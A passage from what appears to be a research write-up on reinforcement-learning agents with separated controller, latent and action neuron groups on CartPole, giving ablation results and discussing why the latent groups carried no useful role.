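| Quadratic | Partial | −50 | −87 |
| Quadratic | Complete | −32 | −179 |
| Leaky | Learned | −112 | −311 |
| Leaky | Partial | −42 | −181 |
| Leaky | Complete | −80 | −281 |

The last column shows that without the direct routes, every set of agents played at about random level. This is again guaranteed for complete separation, since the action groups no longer receive anything from the controller. Learned separation comes close to this, because the middle term weakens the latent groups' connections to the actions. Partial separation is the fairest test, because the latent groups could still reach the actions, yet the agents played at about random level.

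Removing the latent groups entirely lowered the return everywhere, because each neuron divides a fixed total output among its targets. If a controller neuron sends 70% of its output to the latent groups and 30% to the actions, removing the latent groups sends all of it to the actions, more than three times as much as before. The trained policy depended on how much output the latent groups diverted from the actions. Without other tests, an experimenter could easily have mistaken the drop in return for evidence that the agent needed the groups' internal state.

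This outcome is unsurprising because the learning rule's task term gives credit only for direct effects on the action groups. A connection from the controller to a latent group therefore gets no credit for what that group might pass on later. CartPole also requires little memory, because the observation already includes the speeds of the cart and the pole. Ramavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the latent groups to compute anything useful, and suggest letting activity persist from one observation to the next so that these groups could hold a memory.

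The action groups perform their assigned role only because the agent's choice is defined by which group wins. The latent groups had no such link to behaviour, and naming them did not create one. Béna and Goodman found that modules sharing an input specialised much less than modules with separate inputs, and specialised mainly when each was too small to handle the whole task. The latent groups all received the controller's signals, and the direct routes could handle the whole task without them.
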